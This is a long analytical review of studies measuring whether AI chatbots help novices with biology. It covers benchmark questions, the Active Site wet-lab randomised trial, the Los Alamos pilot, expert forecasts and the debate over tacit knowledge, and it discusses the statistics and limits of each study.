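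Part of the loss probably occurs when people ask the model the question. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave online workers 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Half the workers had help from GPT-4o and half from a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. A benchmark program gives the model the full question and every answer option, whereas people's messages were more ambiguous. People also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

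As a result, GPT-4o's lead over the weaker model shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used them, and to 5 when people first tried each question themselves. A model's accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of how much it helped people answer that question. The correlation was about 0.26, so accuracy accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's gains. Random measurement error partly explains the low correlation. The questions were not about biology and the models are old, but the results are a reason not to assume that a 10-point lead on a benchmark gives users a 10-point advantage.

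People also have to decide whether to believe the AI's reply. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. People with AI generally did better than people without it. But where the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and people with the AI 90%.

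Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. A novice answering virology questions is closer to the hotel case. The losses also appeared mainly when people chose among fixed options, as they do on the VCT, rather than when they created something. Most of these experiments used older AI systems that made predictions rather than holding conversations, so they are only loosely comparable to chatbots.

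Practice might reduce the loss, provided people find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its advice. The evidence is tentative because no experiment varied the feedback itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the answers to most of the tests from the staff who ran the sessions. This protected the results from bias, but it also meant that the staff could not tell a participant which model had been right, even after two months of work.

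### Checking, trusting and being sure

Participants' notes show that they often checked the models' answers rather than simply copying them. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 80.5% of those with AI asked a model for a direct answer at some point, 83.1% tried to verify a model's output, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to trust. (These percentages fit a total of 77 cases, but the study had 57 participants, so the analysis probably counts each person once per benchmark attempted.) One participant reported having to search elsewhere after two models gave conflicting answers about a detail of a virology question.

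Greater deference to the models was associated with better scores. Checking may have lowered the novices' scores by leading them to abandon correct answers. It is equally possible that people deferred on the easier questions, where the models agreed with each other and were usually right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to instruct some participants to defer and others to check.

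AI also affected how sure people felt. Both groups were overconfident, but the group with AI was less overconfident at a given level of confidence. When participants said they were 100% sure, about 45% of their answers were right with AI and about 35% without. However, the AI group reported confidence near 100% much more often. Someone acting on these answers would often have been certain and wrong, which carries no penalty on a test but could ruin an experiment.

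Refusals might also prevent users from benefiting from a model's skill. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is the share of participants' free-text notes in which a language model found no complaints about safeguards, so someone who met a refusal but did not write about it would count as having had no difficulty. Still, participants' scores rose so much that refusals probably did not stop most of them from using the models on these tests.

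### The exception on Humanity's Last Exam

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, above both the average model (10.7%) and the best one (21.1%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured questions. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the questions are public, and a few participants found some of them online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on this test early for that reason.

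Participants also attempted only 18 questions. Their 27.8% would be 5 right answers, and the best model's 21.1% would be about 4. A difference of about one question, on a test with some of its material exposed, is poor evidence that novices added anything to the models.

### When everyone starts with the key paper

Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which AI did not help. The internet group averaged 0.582 out of 1 and the AI group 0.534. On the other long tasks, the gains from AI could be large. On ABC-Bench's DNA design problem, the average score was 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it.

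The most likely explanation is that all participants, including those without AI, already had the right source. Before they began Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave them the published paper that the problem was based on and two hours to study it. Chatbots are good at finding the right source, so this removed one of the ways they could have helped. One participant without AI wrote that a chatbot seemed less necessary than on earlier tasks because there was little information to track down.

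Measured uplift can depend heavily on whether researchers give participants the relevant paper. Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice finds the paper 20% of the time with a search engine and 80% of the time with AI, and that anyone who has the paper solves the problem 60% of the time. Without AI, 12% succeed (0.2 × 0.6). With AI, 48% succeed (0.8 × 0.6), an uplift of 36 percentage points. If the researchers give everyone the paper, 60% succeed in both groups, so the same AI produces no uplift.

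The correct estimate of uplift would be zero for people who already have the paper and 36 points for people who would have to find it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend that researchers state which tools or working methods the AI is replacing, so that readers know which of these uplifts a trial measures.

The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody ran the task without the paper. Only about 15 people attempted it, so a gap of 0.048 could easily be due to chance, and a real benefit could have gone undetected. The researchers also left a required instruction out of the participants' version of the last part and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria. Refusals may also have affected the result, since two of the four models tested alone on this task refused most or all of it.

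The baseline in the other tests may instead have made the gain from AI look larger. By 2025 an ordinary web search often returned an AI-written summary, which the internet group had to avoid. The gain would probably have been smaller if that group had used the internet as most people now do.

### How strong the evidence is

Chance is an implausible explanation for the overall gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Widening the published interval to match gives an odds ratio between about 2.1 and 8.3, still well above 1.

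The bigger doubts concern who took part and what they knew. Ten people produced all the results on the question-and-answer tests, which is too few to show how uplift varies among different kinds of novice. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so a person new to chatbots might have gained less. The ten also alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. They could have carried what they learned with AI into the next task without it, which would make the measured gain too small.

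Participants knew when they had AI help. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and could stop when they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hour check. They therefore had little reason to cheat, but could easily give up on a hard question when they didn't have AI. If that happened often, part of the gain reflects differences in effort rather than what the models contributed.

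Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, though only 11% of participants used it and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results. Because participants switched freely between models, the gain cannot be credited to any one of them. This is realistic, since people outside a study can also switch between chatbots, but it makes the result hard to compare with a later trial of a single model.

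The outcome was still a benchmark score, though now a person and a model produced it together. A novice who copied a correct answer got the same mark as one who understood it, and several participants wrote that they had been finding answers more than learning the biology. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where novices did the work by hand, those with AI did no better at completing the core tasks than those without it.

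For written questions, the second premise is largely true, but how much of a model's skill reaches the user varies widely. On the human pathogen test, novices with AI matched the average model. On the VCT, they closed a little under 60% of the gap between the internet group's score and o3's, and on the screening task they closed none of the gap. No one could have predicted this pattern from the models' scores alone. Scale AI's summary of the study similarly concludes that a model's capability does not determine the risk by itself, because much depends on how well people can work with it.

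## What happened when novices used AI in a real laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest published attempt to measure how much AI helps novices with practical biology. It tests the third premise in the argument from score to harm, that what people get from a model improves what they do, and part of the fourth, that the improvement extends across a whole project.

### How the trial worked

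Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The typical participant was a bright student who was new to laboratory work, so the group did not represent the general public. About 81% were undergraduates, half came from biological sciences, and a third came from other technical fields. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, which is higher than roughly five in six people score.

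All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the companies' safety filters. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the study ended, so most of the help came from older models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Active Site blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

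Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each and worked alone on five tasks. The warm-up was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, the tasks represent the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

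Active Site told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Two couriers collected the finished samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the people who graded them did not know who had used AI. The statistician and the data analysts did not know either.

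### The planned results

The trial's preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This analysis counted dropouts as not having finished.

The researchers also planned to compare the groups on individual tasks.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
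|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the primary outcome. This could happen because the primary outcome required the same person to succeed at everything. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet group, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA and five did both. With numbers this small, one or two people's results can change which group does better.

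The strongest evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it (P = 0.059). The researchers chose in advance to use a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI made success more likely, not whether it made success less likely. A two-sided test would roughly double the P-value.

A planned supporting analysis covered only the 128 people who kept up their attendance, 64 in each group. Among them, 79.7% grew the cells successfully with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is not much stronger than before, because the analysis mainly removed failures from both groups. Of the 25 people it left out, only two in each group had succeeded. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect on any of the four main tasks, and the tests were independent, the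 chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Hong and colleagues argue that no adjustment was necessary because each task measures a distinct skill. That is reasonable for someone interested in growing cells in particular, but not for someone who picks the most impressive of the four results.

In a planned exploratory comparison, people with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Anyone who had not succeeded by the end counted as having taken the whole study period, so the difference partly reflects the internet group's lower success rate and is not independent evidence of a benefit.

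Participants' own ability may have mattered about as much as AI. AI multiplied the odds of growing cells successfully by about 1.8. Participants who scored 15 points higher on the reasoning test had odds about 1.9 times as high, but this is only a correlation. The researchers found no sign that AI's effect depended on biology experience, but a trial of this size would probably detect only a large difference.

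Each task also had a pre-registered milestone for partial success. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached it when growing cells (75% vs. 64%), assembling DNA (29% vs. 24%) and measuring RNA (18% vs. 9%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the virus task, ten people in each group reached the milestone.

After the trial, but before anyone knew which group was which, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in the virus task to a fifth of the original target. They explain that they had supplied too little starting material for the original target to be realistic. Because they made the change blind, they could not have chosen it to favour one group, but the AI group's lead on this task might have been different under the original target.

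### Analyses added after the trial

Because so few people finished, the planned comparison could reveal little. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with mild assumptions about which effects are plausible and updates them using the data. The model treated the tasks as related, so results on one influenced the estimates for the others, and it accounted for differences in participants' ability.

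The model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. (The number 2.62 also appears in the primary result by coincidence.) The model estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps on such a task.

The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses data from the tasks where the AI group did better. That is a sensible way to use limited data, and three alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. But the researchers had not planned the analysis, and five tasks are too few to support a strong claim about typical tasks. The 1.42 figure is best treated as a reasonable guess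 to test in the next trial.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks, all but the warm-up, into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at later steps. A second model avoided this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

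Some of the steps were also easy to pass. The first required only that participants said they had started. Another required them to request the right materials for assembling DNA, and 56 people in the AI group appeared to have done so. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reviewed participants' notebooks and found that only 29 people had, in their last attempt, used an approach that could have worked. Many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Reaching a later step is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it first appears.

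### What the null result rules out

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates that occurred. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Without AI, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, close to the 53% the planners had assumed. The planners were far too optimistic about the other two core tasks. They had assumed that 58.5% of this group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did, and that 42% would produce the virus, but only 12% did. They had also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, raising success to 85.5%. In the trial, 16% of the AI group succeeded at that task, slightly less than the 18% without AI.

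Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. An 80% chance of detecting that increase would require about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula for a one-sided test.

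The result rules out a large absolute gain for these participants, models and tasks over eight weeks. The observed difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The planners had assumed a 21.6-point gain, which is far above that range. But the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The primary result therefore doesn't show that AI is useless to novices in a laboratory, and the results for growing cells suggest that it gives some help.

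### What experts had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the primary outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet alone | With AI |
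|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was consistent with the result, since five successes in 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The forecast for the AI group was much too high. The median forecaster predicted 27%, but four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

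Virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, compared with about 2 for superforecasters. People who have done this work for years may forget how hard it was to learn, though the survey did not test that explanation. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

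The surprise is a reason to be cautious about expert estimates of how much AI helps, at least until someone has tested them against results. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the forecasters were predicting the outcome of one small trial in which luck played a large part. The forecasts also show that the trial was informative, since a null result would have told people little if most of them had already expected no difference.

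Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also said how they would revise their estimates if a repeat trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the trial would only roughly double their estimate, so they evidently thought that novices' laboratory skill affects the risk, but not proportionally. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and the trial had just shown that many of the same people could misjudge a much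 simpler question.

The median forecast for a repeat with newer models was that 7% of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts are too low, because benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Limits of the trial

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with all the necessary materials. Someone working alone would have to obtain both, so the 5% to 7% who finished are not an estimate of the share of novices who could complete a project in the real world. The trial also did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials, or whether this step stops them however much help they have.

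The tasks were also separate, so participants did not carry the product of one into the next, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the work, especially assembling DNA. In a continuous project, a small flaw at one stage can ruin a later stage. Completing "all three core tasks" meant only that the same person succeeded at each task separately, so the trial tested only part of the fourth premise.

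Results for individual tasks are harder to interpret than the primary outcome. Participants chose what to work on, had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus, and could not start measuring RNA until session 23. If AI helped more people grow cells, more people could try the virus task. The higher success rate on that task could come from those extra attempts rather than from better help with the task itself.

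Other features of the trial could have made the measured benefit from AI too small. Participants could work only during the sessions, and eight weeks may be too short for a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues also note that people are becoming more skilled at using chatbots and that AI tools built for biology have appeared since the trial. They caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

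The trial's main limitation today is that its models date from mid-2025. Current models score far higher on written tests, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the participants' chats. A trial with current models could well find a larger benefit, but its size can't be worked out from the 2025 data.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a routine three-day task. Researchers randomly assigned five of them to use only the internet and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1. Everyone could try twice.

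On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI and three of the five with AI completed all three days. After two attempts, three people without AI and four with it had done so. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for only two of the three without AI and three of the four with it.

The pilot's results favor AI, but with ten people they are very weak evidence. If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which probably raised the success rates and may have hidden part of any difference between the groups.

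The researchers learned more from watching people work. In an earlier version of the study, participants used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no such button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. The researchers conclude that studies like theirs should focus on recording how AI changes what people do, rather than on reaching statistical significance. That is good advice for a pilot, but observation alone cannot measure uplift.

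The pilot and the Active Site trial also show how hard it is to choose a suitable task. The Los Alamos researchers thought their task was too easy because most people could complete it without AI. They recommend tasks that almost everyone would fail without AI. The Active Site trial came close to this, so it had too few successes for a precise comparison. Good measures of partial progress can make up for some of the lost precision.

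### Later trials and trained biologists

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised laboratory trial with models newer than those of 2025, though companies may have run trials without publishing them. Before their own trial, Hong and colleagues knew of only a few laboratory studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, all of them very small or short. In its review of the evidence on how AI affects people's skills, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) discusses only one randomised laboratory trial, the one by Hong and colleagues. Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026, but it used the 2025 participants' records.

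There also appears to be no randomised trial of AI help for trained biologists in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They suggest that specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. The Active Site trial cannot show whether these predictions are right, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

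Chan and colleagues describe how junior researchers used an AI system called CRISPR-GPT to plan gene-editing experiments, which then worked. This shows that trained people can use such help, but not how many would have succeeded without it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. GovAI expects trials of experts to be substantially harder to design and run than trials of novices, and wants researchers to start piloting the expert trials now.

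## Why strong benchmark scores did not become laboratory success

The models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were among the best available on biology tests, but novices who used them completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. The models may have helped more than this result suggests, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Refusals are unlikely to explain the result, because the trial used the models without their safety filters.

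Four explanations remain. The novices may have lacked hands-on skill that text cannot convey. The models may have given wrong advice. The novices may have failed to get useful information that the models could have provided. And benchmark questions, which experts write, may be easier for a model to answer than the questions novices ask.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but it matters which contributed most to the lack of laboratory success, because newer models would not address them all equally. Newer models can correct wrong advice and may cope better with vague questions, but better text does not give anyone practice at the bench.

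### Hands-on skill

The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends more on skill than on knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, describes skill as often the main barrier for an untrained person. It fits this view that both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. Since both groups had YouTube, what they learned from it could not count as uplift from AI.

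The rating is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because people in the AI group could split their votes among several models from three companies, and they used AI more often than any single internet resource.

The AI group's clearest lead was in growing cells, which requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The group also needed fewer attempts at this task. AI made no visible difference to assembling DNA, which begins with a step on a computer. If anything, these results are evidence against missing hands-on skill being the main obstacle, because AI should then have helped least with the most manual tasks.

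This contrast could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the two tasks overlap widely. Still, mentors traditionally teach people how to grow cells, and more than half of the group without AI managed it alone.

### Wrong advice on a computer task

Better evidence on the DNA task comes from Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, who reconstructed what participants did and when, and read their conversations with the models. They began with the computer step, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a method for joining them. The team chose this step because participants had to get it right to succeed, a model with enough context should be able to help, and participants' notebooks made the outcome easy to check.

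In the trial's original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA. The other 44 appeared to have chosen the right materials and then failed at the lab work, so hands-on skill seemed to be the bottleneck.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the step according to what each person used in their last attempt.

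| People in the AI group who... | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | – | 29 |
| Assembled the DNA | 12 | 12 |

The recoding attributes most of the failures to work done at the computer rather than at the bench. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 used pieces or a method that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed with a workable approach. Counting only people with a workable approach raises the success rate at the bench from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift, and that the hands-on barrier may be lower than the original coding implied.

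The paper presents 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed there anyway. The 29 who chose correctly were probably more able or more careful than the rest. But the figure could also be too low, because the 29 include anyone who found the right combination only in the final week and had little time to practise with it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

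The 41% also describes only people who had AI, so it is not a treatment effect. Comparing it with the same percentage for the internet group would not give one either, because the people who choose correctly are not a random sample of their group.

Randomisation makes the whole groups comparable, but not the people in them who reach a later step. Suppose, as an invented example, that the groups with and without AI each have 100 people, of whom 20 are skilled with their hands. With the right pieces, 60% of the skilled people succeed at the bench and 20% of the others do. Without AI, only the 20 skilled people find the right pieces, and 12 of them succeed. With AI, 40 of the others also find the right pieces, and 8 of those 40 succeed. AI has raised the number of successes from 12 to 20, but the success rate among people who chose correctly has fallen from 60% to 33% because AI brought less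 skilled people to the bench.

Hong and colleagues also found in the transcripts that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials for the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but got them right at a similar rate, at least under the original coding. Wrong advice is therefore a better explanation for AI's failure to help with this task than for any harm to performance. Active Site reports that the AI group was ahead at every step of the task except the last.

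A novice may not recognise wrong advice, and may stop looking once a model has supplied an answer. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about details of films. Access to AI advice cut their accuracy from 27% to 9% and their share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%.

Laboratory work gives more feedback than a film quiz. Participants could send in their DNA for sequencing and get the results within a day. But a beginner cannot easily tell whether a failure came from the plan or from their handling, and one who blames their handling may repeat a plan that cannot work.

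### How participants used the models

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph lets a beginner show a problem they cannot name. METR mentions this as a possible sign that participants were slow to learn to use the models, but expects researchers will need more data to know whether images help.

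Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much participants used the models and how well they did at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). They read this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use brings more success, and suggest that using the models well may take more prompting skill than participants had after four hours of training.

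This is weak evidence either way. The interval for heavier use includes odds of success 2.7 times as high. Participants chose how much to use the models, and people who are stuck probably ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. The amount of text is also a poor measure of skill, since a long series of vague questions uses more tokens than one precise question. The analysis covered only the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether better use of the models would have helped with assembling DNA, where the models' advice was often wrong.

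Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. That is reasonable, but the disappointment doesn't show which limitation mattered, because people can get useless replies either from a weak model or by asking a good model poor questions.

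The digital study by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that users fail to draw out some of a model's ability, because the models alone often outscored the novices using them. Yet those novices still gained a great deal from models about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so poor elicitation does not fully explain the laboratory result. One important difference is that participants in the digital study were given written questions, while those in the laboratory had to work out what to ask.

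### Expert questions and beginners' questions

Hong and colleagues point out that people often read scores on tests such as the VCT and LAB-Bench as a guide to how useful a model would be to a novice, even though experts wrote the questions in technical terms. An expert can also spot a poor answer and ask a good follow-up question.

For comparison, an experienced baker might ask why a dough with a stated amount of water collapsed after rising for four hours in a warm kitchen, while a beginner might ask only why the bread is flat. A model that answers the experienced baker correctly may give the beginner a list of ten possible causes, or confidently pick the wrong one.

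Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much worse at handling low-quality prompts than 2026 models are. This makes it hard to separate the models' errors from the users' errors. If a model answers a complete question correctly but a vague one incorrectly, a reader of the transcript can blame the model, the user or the benchmark that used only complete questions.

The difference between the tasks also fits this explanation. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a common procedure that a beginner can ask for by name. The DNA task required the model to analyse particular sequences and recommend particular pieces, so a participant who left out part of the problem could not expect a reliable answer.

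Researchers could measure the effect of phrasing by having novices describe each VCT problem in their own words, then giving the same model both the original and the novice versions. The difference between the two scores would estimate how much of the model's performance depends on an expert asking the question. This test would still leave out the conversation that follows, in which a good model might ask the novice for the missing details.

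### Whether newer models would have changed the result

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the 2025 transcripts. In their summary graphic, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. They suggest that future trials could find greater uplift.

Errors by older models often disappear in newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimated that 44% had expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as inventing references. The tendency to make false statements about specialised subjects, which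 is closer to what went wrong in the DNA task, had weakened but not disappeared.

Better advice from a model is a reason to predict more uplift, but it does not show that uplift has increased. Like a benchmark score, the accuracy of the advice describes the model. The advice can change the result only if a novice asks for it, believes it and carries it out.

In the trial, 16% of the AI group succeeded at the DNA task, against 18% of the internet group. The AI group's rate might have been higher if the 31 people who used an unworkable approach had received the right advice and followed it. If 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, the same rate as people who chose a workable approach, there would have been about 13 more successes, and the group's rate would have been about 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, it would have been about 24%. If none of them had the necessary hands-on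 skill, it would have stayed at 16%.

The same correction to the models' advice could therefore produce no uplift on this task or almost a doubling. The effect on the trial's primary outcome is even harder to predict, because someone who assembles the DNA with better advice may still fail to produce the virus.

The researchers also began the reanalysis with a step where they expected a language model to be useful. Finding that the model was the weak point there does not show that models were the weak point in the manual steps.

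### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The benefit of better advice depends on how much of the remaining difficulty is tacit knowledge and how hard that knowledge is to acquire. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that many people overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. They write for SecureBio, and Mak also worked on the transcript reanalysis.

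Jia and colleagues' main complaint is that the term covers very different things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. Some is bodily skill, and some exists only in the way a team works together. They also rank laboratory skills by how long it takes to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
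| Carrying out a written protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, which many people have. US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues add that instructions are easy to find and many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They conclude that governments and companies should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe.

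Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that risk assessments of AI and biology leave out the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require. In this view, people acquire laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, and even a model trained on the whole internet cannot pass them on.

Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. The popularity of YouTube among the trial's participants is consistent with this, since a video can convey part of what a novice once had to learn from someone in person.

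The trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Most participants learned to measure tiny volumes accurately and to grow cells within eight weeks, without a teacher. This is better evidence than the number of biology degrees, because students have teachers, and Olvera considers teaching essential.

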